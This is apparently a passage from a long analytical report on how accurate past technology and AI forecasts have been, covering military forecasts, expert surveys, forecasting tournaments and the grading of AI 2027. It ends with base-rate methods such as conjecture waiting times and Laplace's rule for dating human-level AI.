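Ten senior army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 assessments. A statement counted as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested the system, was selling it, or was using it, even experimentally. Where the assessors disagreed, the final score was the prevailing one, with extra weight for those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

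| Kind of technology | Category | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Weapons for visible targets | 0.50 |
| Physical | Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Physical | Protection | 0.67 |
| Physical | Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Information | Command and control | 0.81 |
| Information | Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Information | Sensing | 0.95 |

The 38 statements about information technologies scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 about physical technologies scored 0.65. Chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than 1 in 200 samples, or about 1 in 30 if half-true statements count as failures.

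Weapons for visible targets did worst partly because the sources contradicted each other. Peters's novel put lasers and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while O'Hanlon's book said that neither would be available on ground or air platforms, so at least two of the nine statements in this category had to be wrong. Kott reports in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (War on the Rocks) that a combined measure of such weapons' performance has grown steadily for 700 years. That trend evidently wasn't enough to predict when lasers and electromagnetic guns would arrive, perhaps because they work on different principles from earlier guns.

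The assessors scored the statements by 2018, before the forecast date. Scoring early could only lower the scores of most statements, since a missing system might still appear in the last two years. The opposite was true for the few negative forecasts, such as the one that battery-driven battlefield vehicles would not be available.

Some of the statements were also easy to get right, such as the forecast in O'Hanlon's 2000 book that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Nobody asked ordinary newspaper readers to judge the same statements in the 1990s, so it's hard to tell how much of the 0.76 reflects skill. Armies also pay for much of this research, and their advisers made some of the forecasts, so a few forecasts may have helped bring about what they predicted.

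Kott and Perconti also offer a more generous measure, which counts a statement as correct if researchers had made significant progress in that direction and were still working on it. By that measure, 72 of the 81 statements (89 percent) were correct. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly argues that a forecast need not be accurate to be successful. A measure this generous may suit a manager deciding which research to fund, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a date, because "human-level AI in twenty years" would have passed it in almost any decade since the 1950s.

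### Computers and everything else

An older list shows the same advantage for information technology. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate these forecasts, and the panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. The share was about 80 percent in computing and communication and below about 50 percent in the other fields.

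Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising, and its costs falling, in 1967. But the economist John Kay (1998) thinks that extrapolating from 1966 would have given the wrong pace in nearly every field. In *The future is not what it used to be*, he argues that anyone who projected past progress would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics.

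If Kay is right, computing forecasts may score well partly because people underestimated how fast the field would move. The panel asked whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. When a field moves faster than expected, most innovations arrive early, and each early arrival counts as a success even if the forecaster expected it decades later.

### Whether something happens, and when

The lowest figure, 14 percent, comes from a study that counted a forecast as a failure if the event came too early as well as too late. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event missed its predicted date by no more than 30 percent of the forecast interval. A 25-year forecast would have to come true between 17.5 and 32.5 years after it was made. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years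 ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye's team removed forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the 14 percent covers only forecasts of 11 to 20 years.

The table applies both rules to a forecast made in 1995 that a technology would exist in 2020.

| Technology appears in | Available by the date? | Within 30 percent of the interval? |
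|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Right | Wrong |
| 2015 | Right | Right |
| 2025 | Wrong | Right |
| 2035 | Wrong | Wrong |

The choice of scoring rule can make a very large difference to measured accuracy. Suppose that many technologies each have a constant chance of about 5.5 percent a year of arriving if they haven't already, and that a forecaster who knows nothing about timing predicts that all of them will arrive in 25 years. The forecaster would score 76 percent if a forecast counts as correct whenever the technology exists after 25 years, but only 21 percent if the technology must arrive between 17.5 and 32.5 years, because most of the others arrive sooner.

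The military forecasters may have known much more about timing than this, but their average of 0.76 can't show it, because it includes no penalty for a technology that appeared a year after the forecast. The average is better evidence that they could pick out technologies that would exist within two or three decades.

The scoring rule doesn't explain everything, because the same rule later gave a much higher figure. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) describes commissioning a follow-up from the 2013 team, this time with forecasts made more than twenty years ahead. The resulting study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), checked 435 forecasts from government, industry and think-tank documents, covering population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Of the 260 made more than twenty years ahead, 94 (36 percent)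 came true on time. Among technology forecasts over all time spans, 37 percent did.

| Years ahead | Forecasts checked | On time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 | 260 | 36% |

Thirty years look as easy to forecast as ten in this table partly because the permitted error grows with the length of the forecast, from three years either way at ten years to nine at thirty. In Mullins's own model of random guessing, a guess succeeds 12 percent of the time at ten years and 32 percent at thirty. Ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as guesses, while the longest forecasts did only slightly better. The report compares all three groups with one average guessing rate of 21 percent, which hides this decline in their advantage over guessing. Muehlhauser doesn't find the guessing model convincing, and its results depend on an assumption that every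 event falls within a 59-year period.

Mullins also recorded whether events happened at all. Of the 423 forecasts left after she dropped 12 extreme cases, 236 (56 percent) had come true, but only 152 (36 percent) on time. She concludes that forecasters are as likely to name a date that is too late as one that is too early, but she could measure the error only for events that had happened. Many of the other 187 forecasts must have been too optimistic, and counting them would make dates that are too early more common than dates that are too late.

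Forecasts from quantitative trends came true on time in 48 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for forecasts from expert opinion. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 Delphi study, so the low rate may reflect that panel's accuracy more than that of experts in general. It may therefore be weak evidence against surveys of AI researchers, which also collect expert opinion.

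The evidence also conflicts on whether experts can predict what will eventually happen, even if they get the timing wrong. Fye and colleagues thought they could, because more of the events forecast by experts in their data had occurred than of those forecast by any other method. In the later data, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any time, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends.

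### Long-range judgement outside technology

In 2011, the psychologists Parente and Anderson-Parente published one of the few other checks on thirty-year forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions is a very small sample.

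The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a much larger set of forecasts. He asked experts about political and economic events 1 to 25 years ahead, such as whether a given state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within 25 years. The questions had fixed answers, so he could compare the experts with random choice. When he published his main results in 2005, no 25-year forecast had come due, and most of his "long-term" results covered three to five years. He later wrote that accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". It was still significantly better than chance, as *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* points out, though people sometimes take his remark to mean that experts can foresee nothing beyond five years. Most of the 25-year forecasts were due by 2022, and Muehlhauser notes that Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the long-range questions in 2023.

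Economists can sometimes make well-calibrated forecasts over even longer periods. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied statistical models to historical data from many countries and forecast up to 50 years ahead. They checked whether ranges meant to contain the outcome 68 percent of the time did so. For economic growth, inflation and labour productivity growth, several models came close to 68 percent in the median country. But in Mullins's collection, economic forecasts did worst, with 18 percent on time. The two results are compatible because a range, unlike a single predicted figure, can be made wide enough to allow for ignorance. Lunsford and West also had long series of measurements to work from.

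Better evidence is scarce mainly because most old forecasts can't be scored. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and Muehlhauser points out that being right half the time is good calibration for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90 percent. Many had no reason to expect that anyone would check. Others used vague terms. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 might mean machines that pass IQ tests or machines that beat people at chess. Another forecast was that the military would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Mullins's researchers found that the bazooka had fitted that description since 1942 and suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

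A new experiment could avoid these faults, but its first long-range result would take more than twenty years. Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn little of value from the existing exercises about whether long-range forecasting works.

### Applying the record to AI

The 80 or 87 percent success rates of forecasts about computing and military information systems are too high to expect of AI forecasts, even though AI is an information technology. The military forecasts mostly extended known engineering to smaller sensors, better networks and more capable drones. To count as a success, a system also needed to exist in only one country, even as an experiment. Most of the assessors who scored the forecast of an unmanned tank, gun or mortar gave it full marks in 2018. HLMI covers every task, so demonstrating one would not be enough.

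These scores also leave out technologies the forecasters failed to foresee, though Kott and Perconti acknowledge that such misses can be as serious as predicting a technology that never comes. A forecaster can therefore score well by sticking to safe subjects. A National Academies committee complained that one forecasting exercise kept to well-understood technologies and neglected wild cards. Even the people building a technology sometimes misjudge it. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of wireless telephony, whose success surprised some of its promoters.

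The record is least useful if human-level AI needs a new insight, because few of the forecasts in these collections were about when an insight would come. In the 1990s, laser-guided munitions and networked sensors did not depend on an undiscovered idea. The military results are a fair precedent only if larger versions of present systems will be enough for human-level AI, and even then only for the claim that such machines will exist within a few decades.

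There is no comparable record for estimates of 100 to 200 years. According to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, there is no known data set of forecasts more than a century ahead that could be used to measure their accuracy.

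## How have recent forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Since 2016, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests a few years later. But several well-known forecasts of when AI would take over people's work were too early. All of these forecasts concern narrower events than human-level AI, but people can check their outcomes.

### Milestones in the researcher surveys

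Besides asking about human-level AI, AI Impacts asks researchers when AI will reach particular milestones. Most of the table below comes from its 2016 survey and the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The table gives the date by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance of AI reaching each milestone, except for the mathematics olympiad, where the figures are probabilities from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

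| Milestone | Forecast | Met | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top poker players | Mid-2021 (2016 survey) | July 2019 | Pluribus, by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, won at Texas hold 'em |
| Beat people at Atari games | Late 2033 (2016 survey), 2024 (2019 survey) | March 2020 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 (2016 survey) | About 2021 | OpenAI's Codex wrote short functions from descriptions |
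| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% or 8.6% chance of the actual result (2022 tournament) | July 2025 | AI systems reached a gold-medal score |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | Mid-2020 (2016 survey) | Not by January 2022 | An annual competition |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 (2016 survey) | No clear case | AlphaGo needed far more games |

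Grace and colleagues published the Python and Go dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* recalculated the other 2016 dates using a different average, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The Go forecast, with its condition, is still open. It would make no sense without the condition, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey began.

Four of the six milestones came early, but this doesn't show that the researchers were too cautious, because settled cases over-represent early arrivals, as they do for forecasts of a century. *Forecasting AI Progress* avoids this problem by comparing the number of milestones expected by January 2022 with the number met. The 2016 answers implied about 3.9, and two were met. The 2019 answers implied 1.7, and one was met. Neither difference is statistically significant, but if anything, the researchers had expected slightly too much progress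 by then.

The wording of the question also affects how forecasts score. In 2016, AI Impacts asked when a milestone would be feasible, meaning one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore shows only the latest date by which the milestone became feasible. An unmet milestone may already be feasible but of no interest to any leading lab, as could easily be true of Angry Birds. The 2019 survey asked instead when somebody would achieve the milestone and make it public, which is easier to check.

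Some of the dates moved so far between surveys that they can't have rested on much evidence. The date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller went from 2059 to 2034 in about three years, and the date for doing well in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. But according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 15 of the 18 milestones it compares with 2016 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts had kept all the old milestones in the questionnaire, including any that labs had arguably met already, so some respondents were probably forecasting events that had already happened.

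### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and climate or superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests about world events. They tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute scores the forecasts on those 38 questions.

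Both groups underestimated AI on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and on the mathematics olympiad. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
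| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen. Even for linked outcomes, that chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the experts put at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. This looks more like a shared error than bad luck, though a single misjudgement about language models would have been enough to cause it.

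The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but this doesn't show that experts forecast better in general. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In these cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and were closer only on AI, where progress was fast.

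Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still showed no advantage over continuing the trend.

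### The expert panel

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a fixed panel every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, respondents give a low, a middle and a high estimate, and they can explain their reasons. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than respondents needed for AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

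Sarma and colleagues point out that asking the same people repeatedly may also help to separate real changes of mind from noise, and to show who updates sensibly when new evidence arrives. With a fresh sample each time, the median may change only because different people answered.

Some of the panel's short-range forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after these forecasts were made.

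The miss is less dramatic than it sounds. The benchmark's problems change each quarter, so later systems could score lower than GPT-5.2 did on the set for the third quarter of 2025. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that this set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four leading models before it had solved one each and three different problems in total. A model that solves 14 percent of such problems on average would solve at least five of 15 about one time in twenty, and the more models are tested, the more likely it is that one of them will do so.

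The median expert expected a score of 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-style mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026. The panel's forecast was about the easier tiers, so 75 percent was very likely far too low. In spring 2026 the experts also expected the longest task horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

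The panel's date for AGI is much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups consider 80 percent likely. To count as AGI under the report's demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

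The panel's even chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional, though newspapers could easily report it without the condition. Someone who holds both median views gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050, since half of 80 percent is 40. The experts' conditional chance reaches 75 percent in 2065, or 60 percent overall, so this person's unconditional median date is between 2050 and 2065.

Strictly speaking, the question was when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Murphy and colleagues asked a similar question about 2030, namely which scenario panellists would say they were in, but first reported the result as a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording after critics objected, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

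### Forecasts that were too early

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have passed or nearly passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A forecast limited to image analysis would have been more accurate, but it would not have justified his advice, because radiologists do more than read images and software could pass many image tests without replacing them.

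In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code. Across the software industry, the forecast had proved wrong by September 2025. It was closer at Anthropic. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool, as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of merged code in May 2026, which suggests that even Anthropic had not clearly reached 90 percent fourteen months after the forecast.

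Even if AI had written 90 percent of code by the forecast date, programmers would still have had more than a tenth of their former work, because someone has to decide what the code should do and check that it does it. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in their coding.

Other early dates were more clearly wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin wrongly predicted that AGI, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, would exist by the end of that year, and he offered to bet up to $100,000 on it.

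### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* includes numerical predictions that can be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, compares the predicted speed of each change during 2025 with the actual speed. Overall, events moved at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. In July 2026 the group raised this figure to about 75 percent.

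The individual results vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent for 2025, or a median of 84, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the authors didn't want these to dominate.

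A score below 100 percent doesn't by itself show that the authors were overconfident. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline matched Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median was later, so he expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario.

In November 2026, the same team concluded that AI's contribution to AI research, which had been among the quantities behind schedule in the grading of 2025, was now ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. If METR's estimate is right, AI is speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario, according to calculations by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

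The estimate is rough, since METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Even so, the authors all now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 percent chance before 2029. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 below 50 percent. He also complains that people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have done so months earlier.

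Earlier, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had given Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6 percent chance, using a strict definition. The two forecasts aren't about exactly the same event, but such a large difference over so short a period shows how unsettled even forecasts for the next year are.

### Whether any group did better

A survey by the forecasting project AI Digest makes it possible to compare people who expect human-level AI soon with people who don't. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where various measures would stand at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

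| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
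| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on several benchmarks, but they underestimated computer security, underestimated revenue by almost half, and overestimated public concern. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but their overall accuracy was about the same. People with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

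Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because the benchmark was flawed. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems and found that at least 59 percent of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A system that hadn't seen the expected answers would struggle to score much above 84 percent, and both the survey's median and *AI 2027* had predicted higher scores.

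These results don't show that any forecaster was well calibrated, because checking calibration takes many questions. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for computer security, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. If those probabilities were right and the events independent, all three increases would happen about 12 percent of the time, so the outcome is weak evidence either way about the quality of the forecasts.

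Individual forecasters have also had mixed results. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts were also too slow.

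The ranking seems roughly right for this period, but it also matches how fast each group expected progress to be. When a field moves faster than most people expect, those with the fastest forecasts will look best whether or not they know more. Musk's and Amodei's dates would have looked much worse after a slow year, and optimistic experts did poorly on the tournament's climate questions, where progress was disappointing. The order has also changed over time. The superforecasters were more cautious than the experts in 2022, but by spring 2026 their dates for AGI were slightly earlier than the experts'.

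### From two years to thirty

Accuracy over a year or two doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views of the risks by 2100. The 2025 survey likewise gives no reason to prefer early dates for HLMI to late ones. Someone can forecast next year's scores well by knowing the current systems and continuing their trends, but to forecast thirty years ahead they also need to know whether current methods will stop improving, and what will still be missing if they do.

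Whether people who underestimated benchmark scores are also underestimating progress towards human-level AI depends on how they got their dates. A researcher might predict 2060 because she expects test scores to climb slowly until machines can do everything. If the scores climb twice as fast as she expected, she should choose an earlier date. A colleague might predict the same year because he thinks the tests leave out most of what makes a job difficult, so he could accept every new score without changing his mind. Epoch AI describes a disagreement of this kind between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They differ more over what benchmarks show about progress towards human-level AI than over the scores themselves.

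The example of Hinton's radiologists supports the colleague's view, and so does the design of the tests. RE-Bench tasks, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Revenue is harder for him to dismiss. Epoch AI estimates that customers increased their spending with the three AI companies almost fivefold in a year, presumably because they found the systems useful. But a system can be very useful and still need human supervision, so even revenue doesn't measure how far AI is from human level.

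Most surveyed researchers don't seem to have derived their long-range dates from their short-range ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant correlation between respondents' dates for milestones and their dates for human-level machine intelligence. When its team questioned 49 participants from the 2016 survey again, their combined date for human-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, even though AI had reached the poker milestone earlier than forecast in the meantime. With so few people, that change could be due to chance. But if the two kinds of date are unconnected, finding an error in one doesn't help correct the other.

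The AI Futures Project has tried to calculate a correction. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the explosive progress that the scenario places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method is clear and easy to repeat, but it assumes the pace stays at 65 percent, and the project raised its estimate to 75 percent within months.

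The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. An affirmation would count against both groups' forecasts, but if he hasn't made one, the result would barely show which group was more accurate.

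## Can past waiting times date a problem nobody knows how to solve?

A forecaster who doesn't know what today's AI systems lack can look at how long people took to solve other hard problems. The best records come from mathematics, where famous problems seem to stay open for about a century on average. But individual waits vary too much to support a forecast of either 20–30 or 100–200 years.

The simplest way to turn waiting times into a forecast is to assume a constant hazard rate, as for the gambler described earlier, whose failed throws don't bring a six any closer. If the rate is r, the chance that the problem is still open after t years is e^(−rt). The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/r and a median of about 0.69/r. The mean is longer because a minority of problems stay open for a very long time.

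### How long conjectures stay open

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the histories of 18 solved mathematical problems to forecast in New Scientist that P versus NP had roughly a 50 percent chance of being settled by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. One reader objected that a list of solved problems makes waiting times look too short because it leaves out the unsolved ones.

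Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to correct this. They took Wikipedia's list of conjectures and searched for the year each one was stated and the year, if any, it was proved or disproved. They could date 144, of which 60 were solved and 84 were still open in January 2012. An open conjecture gives only a minimum wait, so one from 1912 shows that the wait is longer than a hundred years. The analysis has to include open conjectures because leaving them out would exclude many of the longest waits.

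The number of new conjectures had also grown by about 2 percent a year, roughly in step with the world's population, so most conjectures on the list were too recent to have stayed open for centuries. To allow for this, Hisano and Sornette simulated lists that grew at the same rate and gave each conjecture a random waiting time. They looked for the distribution of waits that best reproduced the real ages and ratio of solved to open problems. They fitted only waits of more than 20 years, because Wikipedia probably omits many quickly solved conjectures.

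With a constant hazard rate, the best fit was 0.01 a year. That gives a mean wait of 100 years, a median of 69 years and a 22 percent chance of a solution within 25 years. The table compares this with a lower rate from a study by AI Impacts.

| Wait | Rate of 0.01 a year | AI Impacts' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 years | 18% | 11% |
| 20–30 years | 8% | 5% |
| 30–100 years | 37% | 28% |
| 100–200 years | 23% | 25% |
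| Over 200 years | 14% | 31% |

So even someone who knew the rate exactly would be unwise to bet on either band. No other constant rate would help much. The chance of a solution in 20–30 years is at most 15 percent, at a rate of about 4 percent a year. For 100–200 years, the chance is at most 25 percent, at a rate of about 0.7 percent a year. To justify more confidence in a narrow band, a forecaster would need a reason to think a solution is especially likely in that period, such as a project with a believable schedule. In 2016, Muehlhauser similarly concluded from expert surveys and hardware trends that only very wide ranges were appropriate for human-level AI. His own 70 percent range was 10 to 120 years.

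The rate is uncertain. Hisano and Sornette thought the data were too sparse, and mathematics had changed too much, for a meaningful conclusion. Three other distributions fitted about as well as the exponential. With Hisano and Sornette's parameters, the mean wait is 72 years in one, about 137 in another, and infinite in the third because it makes very long waits so common.

Nevertheless, their best guess was a 41 percent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. This appears to be a mistake. A constant rate of 0.01 per year gives 41 percent over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives only an 11 percent chance of a solution in the remaining 12.

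*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's study for AI Impacts, also used conjectures from Wikipedia, which AI Impacts collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. The study used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method used in medicine to study survival. For each length of wait, the estimator takes the problems known to have stayed open that long and finds the share that were then solved. A problem that is still open counts up to its present age and then drops out. The result was close to an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means a hazard rate of about 0.006 a year and a mean wait of 169 years.

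Both studies describe problems that people remember, which are not a representative sample. Waits may look too long because hard conjectures are more likely to become famous, or too short because people may remember old conjectures more easily if somebody solved them. Bergal lists both biases, and nobody knows which is larger.

Mathematics may also be a poor guide to AI. One proof can settle a conjecture, whereas human-level AI probably requires many separate advances. Bergal recommends the comparison only as far as open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones.

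### Forecasting from seventy years of failure

A forecaster who distrusts the comparison with mathematics can use the history of AI alone, but that history contains no successes from which to calculate a rate. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for forecasting from an unbroken run of the same result when the underlying chance is unknown. His example was the sun, which had risen every day so far.

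Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing human-level AI, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of m more failures after n have already happened, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within those m years is whatever remains:

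m / (n + m + 1)

If we count from the 1956 Dartmouth conference and human-level AI still doesn't exist in 2026, n is 70. The chance of getting it is then 25/96, or 26 percent, within 25 years and 100/171, or 58 percent, within 100 years. The median date is 2097. Under the rule, the probability is 8 percent for a wait of 20–30 years, 15 percent for 100–200 years, and 26 percent for more than 200 years.

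Elapsed time matters here because the hazard rate is unknown, so each failure is evidence that the rate is low. Elapsed time made no difference in the exponential model, where the rate was known. The rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of success in the next year, which would fall to 1 in 142 after another seventy years without success.

The answer depends heavily on when the counting begins. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), discusses several possible start dates. The table applies Laplace's rule to each, as of 2026.

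| Start | What happened around then | Within 25 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers tried to represent reasoning with symbols | 6% | 21% |
| 1945 | Engineers built the first digital computer | 23% | 55% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth conference | 26% | 58% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 48% | 79% |

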